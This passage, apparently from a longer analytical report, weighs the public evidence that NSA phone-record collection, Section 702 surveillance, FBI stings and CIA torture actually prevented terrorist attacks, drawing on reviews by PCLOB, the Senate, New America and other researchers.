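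The strongest of the four cases for the phone records involved money sent to a terrorist group, not a plot. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a phone in Somalia that it associated with the group, al-Shabaab, and its database showed an indirect connection to a number in San Diego. The FBI found that the number belonged to Basaaly Moalin. It had investigated him several years earlier but closed the case for lack of evidence. It reopened the case, and in 2013 a court convicted him and three other men of sending money to al-Shabaab. Moalin had sent $8,500. Sean Joyce, the FBI's deputy director, told Congress in June 2013 that the bureau could not have reopened the investigation without the NSA's tip. Few officials claimed so clearly that the phone records were necessary.

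The board accepted that the tip had prompted the investigation, but doubted that the tip was necessary. Moalin's number had already come up in other FBI investigations that were still open, so agents might well have noticed it without the tip. The NSA also knew which Somali phone it was interested in, and could have looked for American numbers connected to that phone without collecting everyone else's records. The board granted that ordinary methods might have taken longer or missed the connection, since it was indirect, but saw no sign that speed had mattered.

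The remaining eight cases were no better as evidence. In three, as in the subway, Stock Exchange and Headley cases, the phone records duplicated the FBI's work. The other five were negative reporting, in which the NSA found no American connection to a foreign plot.

### Would it have caught a hijacker?

Defenders of the programme also cited the attacks of September 11, 2001. In early 2000 the NSA was listening to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man named Khalid. He was Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later helped hijack one of the airliners. He was calling from San Diego, but the NSA did not have his phone number and did not realise that he was in the United States. Defenders argued that the NSA would have found him if it had had a database of American phone records. Senator Lindsey Graham told the October 2013 hearing that the government would have known what the hijackers were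 up to.

The board objected that the NSA knew the safe house's number. If analysts thought the calls suspicious, the government could have asked American phone companies for records of calls to and from that number, and so found the caller in San Diego without collecting the whole country's records.

The government also missed many other chances to find Mihdhar. The CIA knew by early 2000 that he belonged to al-Qaeda and had an American visa, but it didn't put him on a watchlist or tell the FBI. For part of his stay in San Diego he rented a room from an FBI informant, and Erwin works out from the dates that he made some of the calls to Yemen from the informant's home. The 9/11 Commission later listed ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot that involved Mihdhar or his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi, and the Justice Department's inspector general listed five for the FBI. Neither list includes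 the NSA's failure to trace the calls, but a congressional inquiry called the fact that they came from inside the country critically important information. Erwin accepts that phone records could have helped to stop the attacks, but thinks this is far from showing that they would have.

The chance that bulk collection would have stopped the September 11 attacks is easy to overestimate, because five things had to happen in turn. The NSA had to trace the calls and tell the FBI, the FBI had to treat the report as urgent, agents had to find Mihdhar, and the search had to lead them to enough of the other hijackers to stop the attacks. If each step had a 70% chance of success once the previous ones had succeeded, all five would succeed about 17% of the time. These percentages are invented, and even a 17% chance of preventing the attacks would have been worth a great deal. But a request for the safe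 house's records offered much the same chance, so only a small part of it can count in favour of bulk collection.

### The case for keeping the database

The board voted three to two, along party lines, to recommend that the government end the programme. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, who had both worked in the Justice Department under President George W. Bush, dissented. They disputed the majority's view that the programme was illegal and objected to how the majority had measured the programme's value.

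Brand argued that a preventive programme should be judged over a longer period. Nobody looked at most of the records, and they were useful mainly because they would be immediately available if a large plot emerged. Some officials made the same point to the board by comparing the database to a burglar alarm or a fire insurance policy, which can be worth having even if there has never been a break-in or a fire.

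Arithmetic partly supports Brand. The board reviewed only seven years of the programme. If the database were decisive against a major attack about once every 20 years, there would be a 70% chance of no such case in seven years.

But the insurance argument would justify almost any database unless somebody estimates how often investigators will face a dangerous plot in which requests for particular suspects' records are too slow or too narrow. The seven years provided some information about this. The board noted that the programme gave no advance warning of the attempts to bomb the New York subway, an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and Times Square in 2010. Brand's main evidence for a large future benefit was the Mihdhar case, which is weak evidence for the reasons the board and Erwin give.

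Cook thought the majority had focused too much on whether the programme had stopped a particular attack. She saw value in a tool that helped investigators confirm information from other sources, decide which leads to follow and gain peace of mind. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had also proposed a "peace of mind" metric at the October hearing. He said that after an attack like the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, the agencies could use the database to check that the attackers were not part of a wider international plot.

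The board agreed that negative reporting could save investigators from wasting time. But the value of a search that finds nothing depends on how complete the records are, and they may have had large gaps. Senator Richard Blumenthal said at a hearing in February 2014 that the NSA had perhaps been collecting only 30% of calls (Senate Judiciary Committee, *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2015). Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a foreign plotter has an accomplice in the United States. If the database would certainly reveal the connection, finding nothing rules out an accomplice. If there is a 30% chance that the records contain it, finding nothing lowers the probability only from 10% to about 7%.

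Cook also complained that the majority had not explained how much additional privacy the bulk programme took away if, as it argued, investigators could obtain nearly everything they needed by other means. She pointed out that analysts saw less than 0.0001% of the information. Part of the answer is that a subpoena gives the government the records of someone it has a reason to investigate, while bulk collection gives it almost everyone's. The majority thought that the government's holding these records could by itself discourage people from calling a journalist or a political group. Cook and Brand considered the harm much smaller when no official ever looks at a record.

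Because the evidence is thin on both sides, the decision depends largely on who has to prove their case. Medine quoted the 9/11 Commission's view that the executive should keep a power only if it can show that the power "actually materially enhances security". Brand would have kept the database until the government had an adequate alternative. Cook also opposed shutting it down, but she agreed that the executive had not yet shown that the programme as designed justified its risks to privacy. Both dissenters wanted the government to evaluate its intelligence programmes regularly, and Cook wanted it to develop ways to measure their value.

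### Other reviews

A panel of five experts appointed by Obama, the President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, had already reported in December 2013. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the group concluded that the phone records programme "was not essential to preventing attacks" and that the government should end it. But one member, the former CIA deputy director Michael Morell, wrote in the *Washington Post* later that month that the programme would probably have prevented September 11. Like Brand, he could accept that the database had not yet been essential and still expect it to be essential in future.

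In January 2014 the think tank New America published *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, by Peter Bergen and colleagues. They studied 225 people linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups whom American prosecutors had charged with terrorism since September 11, and tried to find out what had started each investigation. In most cases it was a traditional method such as an informant or a tip from the suspect's family or community. Bulk phone records played an identifiable role in starting at most 1.8% of the cases, which is four people, the same number as were convicted in the Moalin case. Surveillance under Section 702 played a role in 4.4%. Bergen and colleagues also found that the FBI had waited about two months after the NSA's tip before it began to monitor Moalin's calls, although the programme's defenders had stressed its speed.

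New America's method has different weaknesses from the board's. Bergen and colleagues relied mainly on public records, so they could have missed surveillance that prosecutors kept secret, and in more than a quarter of the cases they could not tell how the investigation had begun. They also studied only people charged in the United States, while most of the NSA's 54 cases were abroad. The board saw the secret files, but only for cases that the agencies had selected. Because New America started with prosecutions and the board started with claimed successes, it would be surprising if both had overlooked a substantial benefit from the phone records inside the United States.

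### After 2014

Moalin and the other three men appealed, arguing partly that the NSA had collected the phone records unlawfully. In September 2020 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that the bulk collection had broken the law. It still upheld the convictions, because the judges had read the classified file and were satisfied that the phone records had not tainted the trial evidence. The court added that any different impression created by officials' public statements was "inconsistent with the contents of the classified record".

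The judges were deciding whether the trial evidence derived from an illegal search, a narrower question than whether the FBI would have found Moalin without the tip. Still, his was the only case in which the board thought the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect. Seven years after officials first cited the case in public, a court that had seen the secret evidence found that they had overstated the role of the phone records.

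By then Congress had replaced the bulk programme, through the USA Freedom Act of 2015, with a system in which the phone companies kept the records and the NSA needed a court's approval to obtain those connected to a particular suspect. The NSA shut this system down in 2019, and PCLOB published a report on it the following year. The system had cost at least $100 million. Over about four years it had produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information that the FBI did not already have. One led the FBI to look into a person, but it took no further action. The other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

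In a separate statement, members of the board warned against assuming that the country is safe "irrespective of, rather than because of" its security programmes, but concluded that for this programme "the game is not worth the candle". They did not rule out that a better-designed programme without some of the 2015 law's restrictions could succeed.

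## Is the case for the surveillance law known as Section 702 better supported?

Yes, although the evidence supports reading foreign suspects' messages more strongly than it supports Section 702 itself, which lets the NSA read them without asking a court about each target. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) had found no case in which bulk phone records disrupted a plot, but when it examined Section 702 later in 2014, it judged the programme valuable.

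PCLOB found about 30 cases in which Section 702 was the "initial catalyst" that identified unknown terrorists or plots, compared with one for the phone records, and about 20 in which it supported an existing investigation. The board's rough count of arrests in these cases was well over 100. Most of the cases came from the list the agencies compiled after Snowden's leaks, so the board was again reviewing successes that the agencies had chosen. But this was equally true of the phone records cases, so it can't explain the difference between the two programmes. That difference is not very surprising, since surveillance under Section 702 starts with a person whom analysts expect to discuss something of interest.

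The board was careful about the two cases it described by name. It now called the Stock Exchange plot in the Ouazzani case "abandoned", and it wrote only that the subway bombing in the Zazi case "might have succeeded" without the intercepted emails, which is about as much as the facts support.

### The surveillance and the law

Even if the intercepted emails were necessary, the government might have been able to get them without Section 702. The older procedure in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also let it monitor foreigners abroad, if it first persuaded a special court that there was probable cause to believe each one was an agent of a foreign power, such as a terrorist group. PCLOB accepted that this might have worked in some cases like Zazi's. The government can also intercept some of the same messages outside the United States under a presidential order, without going to the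 court.

The board's cases make it more likely that the older procedure would have been enough. In the vast majority, the surveillance began with a specific person whom the government reasonably believed to be involved in terrorism. That standard is lower than probable cause, but a court order would have been easiest to get for these people. Section 702 also covers people who only know something about a suspect. A plot that analysts discovered through such a person would be the best evidence for the law, but Zazi was writing to an al-Qaeda courier and Ouazzani's contact was a known extremist.

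The best reply is that the agencies have too many targets to use the older procedure for all of them. An application under that procedure could take weeks, and the agencies had about 350,000 targets under Section 702 in 2025. Even if a lawyer could finish an application in one working day, that many applications would take about 1,500 lawyers a year. Analysts can't know in advance which target will receive an email like Zazi's, so if they monitored far fewer people, they would miss some important messages. The case for the law depends largely on how many they would miss, which the board did not estimate.

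When PCLOB reviewed the programme again in 2023, much of the argument was about a separate measure, which lets the FBI and other agencies search the collected messages for an American by name without a warrant. The Washington Times (2023) reported that all five members agreed on the value of Section 702. The board's main recommendation was that agencies should have to show a court probable cause before searching for an American. Two members refused to sign the report, so people who disagreed sharply about other things still agreed about the programme's value. According to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), the 2023 board specifically noted the value of searches that help to find and warn the victims of foreign hackers. That is evidence for searching the messages, but it doesn't show how often a warrant requirement would have prevented a useful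 search.

### The evidence in the 2026 staff report

PCLOB's staff published the 2026 report on April 2, shortly before Section 702 was due to expire. They concluded that the United States is safer with the programme than without it. Their public evidence is of several kinds, and most of it came from the agencies that use the programme:

| Evidence | What it bears on | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
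| 63% of articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained Section 702 information | Use | The intelligence agencies |
| 24% of the NSA's intelligence reports in 2025 contained it | Use | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) |
| 70% of the CIA's successes against the spread of advanced weapons | Contribution, in words that suggest necessity | The CIA's director |
| 90% of the CIA's successful interdictions of synthetic drugs | Contribution, in words that suggest necessity | The CIA's director |
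| A foiled attack on a concert in Europe | Contribution, with necessity implied | ODNI |

The President's Daily Brief is the intelligence summary that the president receives each day. If an article in it about a missile test draws on satellite photographs, an embassy report and one intercepted email that confirms the date, it counts towards the 63% just as much as an article based entirely on an intercepted call. The agencies' fact sheet *FISA 702* gives the same two percentages and adds that Section 702 supported the NSA's reporting on 100% of the president's priority topics. One useful message on each topic might be enough to produce that figure.

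Use is worth measuring here because one purpose of intelligence is to inform the president, whether or not anyone then stops an attack. The staff also wrote that Section 702 is in many instances "the only means" of collecting the information. This claim of necessity would be easier to assess if the agencies published the share of articles that they could not have written without the programme.

The CIA's percentages sound more like measures of Section 702's effect. According to the Office of Rep. Darin LaHood's *LaHood Questions Senior Trump Administration National Security Officials*, CIA Director John Ratcliffe told the House Intelligence Committee that 70% of the weapons successes and 90% of the drug interdictions were "the result of" Section 702. PCLOB's staff wrote in one place that the programme was "responsible for" these successes, and in another that it had provided "information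 supporting" the drug interdictions. In their fact sheet *FISA 702*, the agencies wrote more cautiously that 90% of the drug disruptions the CIA enabled in 2025 "relied in some way on" Section 702 data. This last wording is probably the most accurate, because the agencies wrote the fact sheet to promote the programme and had no reason to undersell it.

The 70% may also be out of date. In an earlier fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 Value* (2024), the agencies gave the same percentage for weapons, but for 2018 to 2022. If Ratcliffe was repeating that figure, it doesn't cover the period since 2023, which the staff set out to assess. Ratcliffe also gave no total for either percentage, so the share for drugs, which had been 70% in 2023, could have risen to 90% while the number of interdictions fell.

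Accounts of particular cases could in principle show that Section 702 was necessary, but the public ones are too short. The staff wrote that Section 702 information helped to discover an ISIS-inspired plot against a high-profile concert in Europe and enabled foreign police to identify, watch and arrest the plotters. They gave no date, city or names, so an outsider can't find out what the police already knew or how far the plotters had got. Of the six counterterrorism examples in that part of the report, five came from short accounts that ODNI sent to the board in February 2026, and the sixth came from the FBI. The concert example matches the one in the agencies' fact sheet almost word for word.

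At least one example seems to have gained something in the retelling. PCLOB's staff wrote that the FBI had used Section 702 to discover that a hostile state's intelligence officers were in contact with an unwitting American, from whom they wanted information about weapons of mass destruction. What appears to be the same case is in *FISA Section 702 Value*, where the agencies explain that the FBI searched for the American after another agency had reported the contact. On that account the search helped the investigation but did not discover the contact. (The other agency may have learned of it through Section 702, but the fact sheet doesn't mention that.)

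The staff had classified briefings and documents, and the classified version of their report contains much more, so their unpublished evidence may be better. But they did not publish a count of successes by type, like the one the board published for the phone records.

### A board with one member

PCLOB needs a quorum of three of its five members to conduct official business. In 2025 President Trump pushed for the three Democrats to resign, which left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. A quorum had approved the start of the project in December 2024, but none voted on the finished report.

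In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union called the report the product of a single member hostile to civil liberties concerns. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report". Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the programme, thought nobody should fall for it. A spokesperson replied that the board was publishing staff reports under rules a full quorum had adopted in October 2024.

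That reply addresses whether the staff were allowed to publish, but not whether anybody tested their conclusions. When the board assessed the phone records programme, two dissenters criticised the majority's reasoning in print. A staff report produced under one sympathetic member would probably have praised Section 702 whether or not the programme had done much since 2023, so the praise is only weak evidence that it had. The agreement of all five members in 2023 is better evidence, though it is older.

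### What the lapse in June 2026 can show

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. Attempts to extend it temporarily had failed, with opposition from both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Ratcliffe had told Congress in 2025 that losing the programme would be "catastrophic" for the CIA.

But the agencies could keep collecting messages, because the surveillance court approves the programme for a year at a time and the law allows collection to continue until that approval runs out. A Senate record on congress.wiki (2026) dates the court's latest order to March 17, 2026, and the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can go on until March 17, 2027. Companies must still hand over messages until then. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported that some lawmakers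 feared a company would challenge this requirement in court and stop cooperating while the case went on. Advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail in the end.

In November the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA's director wrote to Congress asking for renewal, warning that delay would endanger the lives of Americans at home and troops abroad. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that two Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were pressing for renewal before the newly elected Congress meets. In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), 27 groups asked congressional leaders not to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published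 on December 4, Congress had still not restored the law, and as of November 18 negotiators had not decided whether to include it in the defence bill.

The surveillance has continued in the almost six months since the law expired, so critics can't use an autumn without an attack to show that it was unnecessary, and an attack during those months would not have shown that the country needed the law back.

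Six months would be too short to tell anyway. If Section 702 prevents an average of one attack in the United States every two years, and collection really had stopped in June, the chance of getting through the next six months without an additional attack would still be about 78%. That outcome would be only about 1.3 times as likely if the programme does nothing. Even that ratio is too high, because investigators would still have been working through leads they had collected before June.

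The FBI's searches for Americans come closer to a real withdrawal, because their number fell 95%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. PCLOB's staff saw the drop partly as a sign that new rules were deterring unnecessary searches. They also worried that paperwork and fear of discipline were putting agents off useful ones, and that the bureau could miss threats. Someone with access to the files could review the plots and hacks that came to light after 2023 and check whether a search that nobody made would have revealed them sooner. That person would still learn little about the searches that remain, since agents presumably gave up the least promising ones first.

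To test the collection itself, the agencies would have to stop some of it where the harm is common enough for a loss to show. Drug trafficking is a better candidate than terrorism because the CIA already counts drug interdictions. The agencies could choose some trafficking targets at random, write down what they expect to lose, and then stop monitoring those targets under Section 702 for a year. They would also have to record how often court orders or collection abroad, the real alternatives to the law, supplied the missing intelligence. Outsiders with security clearances, including some critics, would have to judge the results.

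No government is likely to try this with suspected terrorists. A government could instead take closed cases, remove everything that came from Section 702, and give the rest to analysts who had not worked on them. If the analysts still found the plotters, the files would show how much later they found them. The analysts would also need files on harmless people, because it is much easier to find a plot when you know there is one.

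## Would other foiled plots have succeeded, and who stopped them?

Many of the plots on published lists would probably have come to nothing. Most of the listed plots were uncovered through tips, informants and ordinary police work. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checked part of the NSA's list against secret files, but hardly anyone outside government has made such a check. Most of the lists rely on court papers, press reports or an official's word.

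### What a count contains

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, began counting foiled plots against the United States in 2007, when it found 19. By May 2011 it had counted 39, and *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill, 2011) gave the credit "overwhelmingly" to the Bush administration's policies on intelligence and information sharing. *40 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (Carafano and Zuckerman, 2011) added another that September. The list later grew to 92, according to *Islamist Terrorist Attacks and Plots Against the US Homeland Rise to 92* (Walters and Inserra, 2016).

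Erik Dahl, a professor of national security affairs, collects examples of plots to learn how people stop them. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security*, Dahl (2021) counted 230 plots. He has also worked with Martha Crenshaw and Margaret Wilson to compare foiled plots with failed and successful ones, and the research consortium START (2017) summarised that comparison in a brief.

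| List | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Carafano and Zuckerman | Publicly known foiled attacks on the United States since September 11, 2001 | 40 |
| Walters and Inserra | Islamist plots and attacks against the US homeland since then, including successful ones | 92 |
| START | Jihadist plots to use violence in the United States since February 1993, whatever the outcome | 121 |
| Dahl | Thwarted attacks in the United States since September 11, 2001, by terrorists of any ideology | 230 |

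Heritage's count of 92 includes attacks that the security services failed to stop as well as plots that were foiled. In one of them, Dahir Adan stabbed ten people in a Minnesota shopping mall before an off-duty police officer shot him. The totals also change retrospectively. Inserra and Walters (2016), in *Number of Islamist Terror Plots Against the US Rises to 89*, added a man whom the FBI had arrested 14 months earlier, because the Justice Department had only just unsealed his case. In *Executive Summary*, an earlier version of the list, Carafano and McNeill (2009) acknowledged that some trials had ended in mistrials and that prosecutors had dropped charges against some suspects.

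Some plots count as foiled although no official foiled them. On Christmas Day 2009 a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, but his bomb failed to ignite and other passengers held him down. The Heritage Foundation's *30 Terrorist Plots Foiled*, published after that attempt, attributed two of its 30 cases to "sheer luck" and the rest to good policing and intelligence. Calling it luck may slightly understate the role of airport screening, which pushes bombers towards small, awkward devices that are more likely to fail. But a plot in which the bomber boards the aircraft is still a near miss, and it should be counted separately from one that police stopped earlier.

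Only 15 of START's 121 plots, about 12%, succeeded completely. This doesn't mean that the authorities stop nearly nine attacks in ten, because some of the foiled plots might have been abandoned anyway. Four friends who discuss a bombing and then lose interest appear on no list, but if the FBI arrests them a week before they would have lost interest, their plot is listed as a foiled attack. The expected number of attacks prevented by arrests is the sum of each plot's chance of going ahead without them. If 30 of the 40 plots on a list had a 2% chance each and the other ten had a 40% chance each, the arrests prevented 4.6 attacks on average, 4 of them from the ten serious plots. A critic who accepts the same list but gives those ten a 10% chance each would get a total of only 1.6.

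MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, tries to solve this problem by counting only plots at an advanced stage. Its head, Ken McCallum, said in October 2025 that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 "late-stage attack plots" since the start of 2020 (MI5, 2025). He added that they had intervened in many hundreds of other cases, so a looser definition would have made the total many times larger. But MI5 doesn't publish the cases, so outsiders can't check which plots it counts as late-stage.

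The choice of starting date matters too. A year earlier McCallum had put the number at 43 since 2017, according to the BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*. If both figures use the same definition, at least 24 of the 43 date from 2017 to 2019, or about eight a year. Since then the rate has been a little over three a year. MI5 might have become worse at catching plotters, or there might be fewer plotters to catch, perhaps because earlier arrests discouraged them. The count of foiled plots would fall in either case. It would help to know how many attacks took place over the same years, which official speeches tend to mention less prominently. *The Evolving Terror Threat to the UK*, from the defence think tank RUSI, notes that when McCallum announced eight disrupted late-stage plots in November 2022, Britain had suffered three terrorist attacks in the same period.

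In October 2026 McCallum used another measure, more than 50 arrests in operations connected to Iran, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). Arrests are easier to verify than plots, but their number depends even more on what the law prohibits. The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026) records 3,034 terrorism-related arrests in Great Britain in 2025, up 1,114% from 250 the year before. The government banned the protest group Palestine Action that July, and 2,779 of the arrests were for supporting it, without which the increase would have been 2%.

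### Plots that the FBI helped to build

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks most of the American plots were never very dangerous. Mueller (2015) explains in *Terrorism Since 9/11* that his collection of cases began with a 2010 seminar in which each student wrote up one plot to a common outline. The collection covers Islamist cases aimed at the United States and held 50 by 2012. It has a separate category for plots that the authorities essentially created or greatly advanced. In *The Terrorism Delusion* (2012), Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart found that the plotters were mostly amateurs with little ability to build a bomb. Between September 11 and the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, Islamist terrorists in the United States killed people only with guns.

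In *The Informants* (2011), the journalist Trevor Aaronson examined the prosecutions of 508 defendants in terrorism-related cases after September 11 and found that nearly half involved an informant. Stings led to the charges against 158 of the defendants, and 49 were charged over plots that an FBI operative had led. Human Rights Watch's *Illusion of Justice* (2014), which examined 27 federal cases, argued that the FBI had sometimes made terrorists out of people who would otherwise have broken no law, by choosing vulnerable targets, suggesting the plan and supplying the weapons.

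In the best-known example, the "Newburgh Four" planted what they thought were bombs outside synagogues in New York in 2009, and the FBI arrested them. An informant had offered the main defendant, James Cromitie, $250,000, and the FBI had provided the fake bombs and a fake missile. The judge, Colleen McMahon, said at sentencing that the government had thought up the crime, provided the means and removed the obstacles. The law still required her to sentence the men to 25 years in prison. She ordered their early release in 2023 and 2024.

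The Newburgh plot probably could not have become an attack without the FBI. Defenders of stings reply that the aim is to stop people early, and that no responsible agency would wait to see whether somebody who wants to bomb a synagogue can find a competent helper. An al-Qaeda recruiter might have answered the message that an FBI agent answered. Agents also often give suspects a chance to back out, and some refuse it.

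A sting tests fairly well whether somebody would carry out an attack if he had the means, though money or a persuasive friend can make the result unreliable, but it can't test whether he would have found the means without the sting. Suppose a man has a 60% chance of going ahead once he has a weapon. If he wants a large bomb and has a 5% chance of finding someone to build it, there is a 3% chance that the FBI prevented an attack. If he would have settled for a rifle and had a 50% chance of getting one, the chance is 30%. Mueller's point that the plotters couldn't build bombs is therefore less reassuring in a country where guns are easy to buy. The FBI investigated Omar Mateen for ten months, using informants, before closing the case. In 2016 he murdered 49 people in an Orlando nightclub with guns he had bought legally.

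Mateen's case is the strongest sort of evidence for the defenders, because it shows what one suspect did after the FBI left him alone. But the FBI also closes many investigations of people who then do nothing, and those cases are rarely reported. A researcher with access to the files could count how many of the people the FBI investigated and dropped later attempted an attack. That count would understate the danger from the people the FBI arrested, since agents presumably drop the least worrying suspects, but it would be much more informative than either Newburgh or Orlando.

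Trials seldom settle whether a foiled plot would have succeeded. An entrapment claim in an American federal court raises the question of whether the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime, which concerns his willingness more than his ability. The difference is easy to see in Britain, where gun laws are stricter. In *MI5 reports 50-plus arrests in Iran-linked UK operations*, Eichner (2026) cites the conviction of three Islamists over a plot to attack Manchester's Jewish community with automatic weapons. An undercover officer had supplied the guns, which did not work. The ringleader clearly wanted to commit mass murder, but automatic weapons are so hard to obtain in Britain that without the officer he might have had to choose a cruder method.

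### An announcement and what the courts added

On October 31, 2025, FBI Director Kash Patel announced that the bureau had "thwarted a potential terrorist attack" planned for Halloween weekend in Michigan. By the following Monday he had made a stronger claim, posting that the FBI had "stopped a massacre before it could happen" and had probably saved countless lives (WSB-TV, 2025). The Associated Press (2025) reported that it was not immediately clear whether the suspects had the means to carry out an attack, and that a reference to Halloween had prompted the arrests. A defence lawyer denied that there had been a plot.

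*Affidavit in support of a criminal complaint* (Czech, 2025), a 93-page court filing by an FBI agent, gives the bureau's detailed account of three young men from Dearborn and two juveniles. Investigators allege that the men bought guns, practised at shooting ranges and considered attacking gay bars near Detroit, and that one of them scouted an amusement park in Ohio. If so, they were more capable than the Newburgh defendants, because they armed themselves. The Arab American News reported that the three men pleaded not guilty.

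Three men from other states whom officials had linked to the case pleaded guilty in 2026. Two admitted conspiring to support a foreign terrorist organisation, and the third admitted concealing such support (Department of Justice, 2026). The headline *Kent man, 21, pleads guilty to plot to fight for ISIS* (Hunter, 2026) describes one man's offence as a plan to join the group's fighters. The pleas are good evidence that the Islamic State had supporters in the circle the FBI was investigating, but much weaker evidence for the claim that made the news, that somebody in Dearborn was about to carry out a massacre.

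A guilty plea in 2025 confirmed more of what officials had claimed about a plot to attack on Election Day in 2024. The defendant, an Afghan living in Oklahoma, admitted that he had planned the attack for the Islamic State and obtained firearms for it, according to the Department of Justice's *Afghan National Pleads Guilty to Plotting Election Day Terror Attack*. Patel credited the FBI and its partners with detecting and stopping the plot. But the defendant had bought the rifles from people working for the FBI, so the court did not need to decide whether he would have found other weapons in time.

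### How investigators found the plots

Researchers have been better able to establish who discovered a plot than whether it would have succeeded. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2010) examined 86 foiled and executed plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. More than 80% of the foiled plots came to light because the police or members of the public noticed something, such as a suspicious document, a robbery or a neighbour's remark. The sociologist Charles Kurzman found in 2011 that tips from Muslim Americans had led the authorities to the suspects in 48 of 120 cases. These results fit New America's findings about how terrorism prosecutions began.

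Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, reached a similar conclusion from a collection of unsuccessful plots. Police had stopped most of them by conventional means, with help from informants, undercover officers and the public. He also reports that organisations which study terrorism prosecutions consider the government's claims about foiled plots exaggerated. The two findings are compatible, because an informant who stopped a plot may well also be the reason the plot existed.

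Like New America's, these studies rely heavily on public records and may miss secret surveillance. They also tend to record what started an investigation, which is not always what was needed to finish it. An intercepted email started the Zazi investigation, but agents then had to follow him as he drove across half the country. Signals intelligence probably matters more for plots directed from abroad than for the domestic cases that make up the bulk of most American lists.

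Counting how foiled plots were discovered also leaves out the times when the same method failed. The father of the Christmas Day bomber had warned American officials in Nigeria about his son's radical views, and the son still boarded the aircraft. If police also received tips before half of all successful attacks, the number of plots foiled after a tip would reflect how common tips are more than how well they work. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center therefore compares foiled plots with successful ones, and warns that hindsight reveals missed opportunities without showing that using them would have prevented the attack.

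### Twenty successes of the CIA's interrogators

After September 11 the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and tortured some of them. Interrogators waterboarded prisoners, kept them awake for days and slammed them against walls. The agency called these methods "enhanced interrogation techniques" and told the White House, Congress and the Justice Department that they had thwarted attacks and saved lives. It said the techniques were necessary because they produced information it could not have obtained otherwise, and government lawyers relied on that claim when they approved the techniques.

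In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary, of about 500 pages, of its study of the programme. The committee's staff had access to more than six million pages of CIA cables, emails and other records. They identified at least 119 prisoners and found that the CIA had used the techniques on at least 39. To test whether torture had worked, they selected the 20 successes the agency had cited most often or most prominently. For each one they built a timeline showing who had supplied each piece of information, when, and whether interrogators had already used the techniques on that person.

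The committee concluded that all 20 claims were wrong in fundamental respects. In some cases, the success had no connection to anything a tortured prisoner said. In the rest, either the government already had the information from another source or the prisoner had given it before being tortured. The agency chose these examples itself, as the NSA did for its phone records, which makes their failure more significant.

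One of the 20 was the "dirty bomb" plot of Jose Padilla, an American whom the FBI arrested at a Chicago airport on May 8, 2002. The CIA attributed his capture to its interrogation of Abu Zubaydah, whom Pakistani and American officers had seized in Pakistan that March. But Abu Zubaydah described Padilla and a companion to FBI agents in April, and the CIA didn't begin using its approved techniques on him until August, when Padilla had been in custody for almost three months. Pakistani officials had independently alerted the Americans to Padilla.

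The plot was also absurd. Padilla got the idea from a satirical article on the internet, which told readers to enrich uranium by swinging it round their heads in a bucket. In 2005 a CIA officer complained in an email that the agency would never expunge the plot "from the lore of disruption". The CIA later admitted that it had decided early on that the plan could never have worked, but had still sometimes cited it until 2007. Padilla was dangerous in other ways, since he had trained with al-Qaeda. In 2007 a jury convicted him of conspiring to support terrorism abroad, but prosecutors did not charge him over the dirty bomb plot.

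Another case was the "Second Wave", a plan by Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the organiser of the September 11 attacks, to have Southeast Asian recruits crash an airliner into the tallest building in Los Angeles. The CIA claimed that its techniques had uncovered the plot and a cell of 17 students in Karachi assigned to carry it out. The committee found that a foreign government had arrested the leader of the original group, Masran bin Arshad, in early 2002 and learned of the plan from him. The CIA did not capture Mohammed until March 2003.

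The students were a different group. Pakistani police arrested them in September 2003, after the capture of Hambali, a senior Indonesian terrorist whose brother was one of them. Under torture, Hambali said he was preparing some of the students for attacks on the United States. He later retracted this, saying he had told his interrogators what he thought they wanted to hear, and CIA officers on the spot found the retraction believable. CIA records also contained doubts that the students knew of any such plan. The techniques seem to have contributed to the belief that a cell existed, and that belief then served as evidence that the techniques had stopped a cell.

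### Why reviews of the same files disagreed

The CIA had answered a draft of the study in June 2013. It conceded mistakes in several cases. For example, it had once credited Mohammed's interrogation with the arrest of Saleh al-Marri, although the FBI had arrested him in December 2001. But it insisted that information from prisoners who had undergone the techniques had helped to thwart attacks, and it still cited the Second Wave case as an example of their value. It said interrogations had helped it find Hambali and, through him, the students, who might have joined later attacks even if they knew nothing of the first plan.

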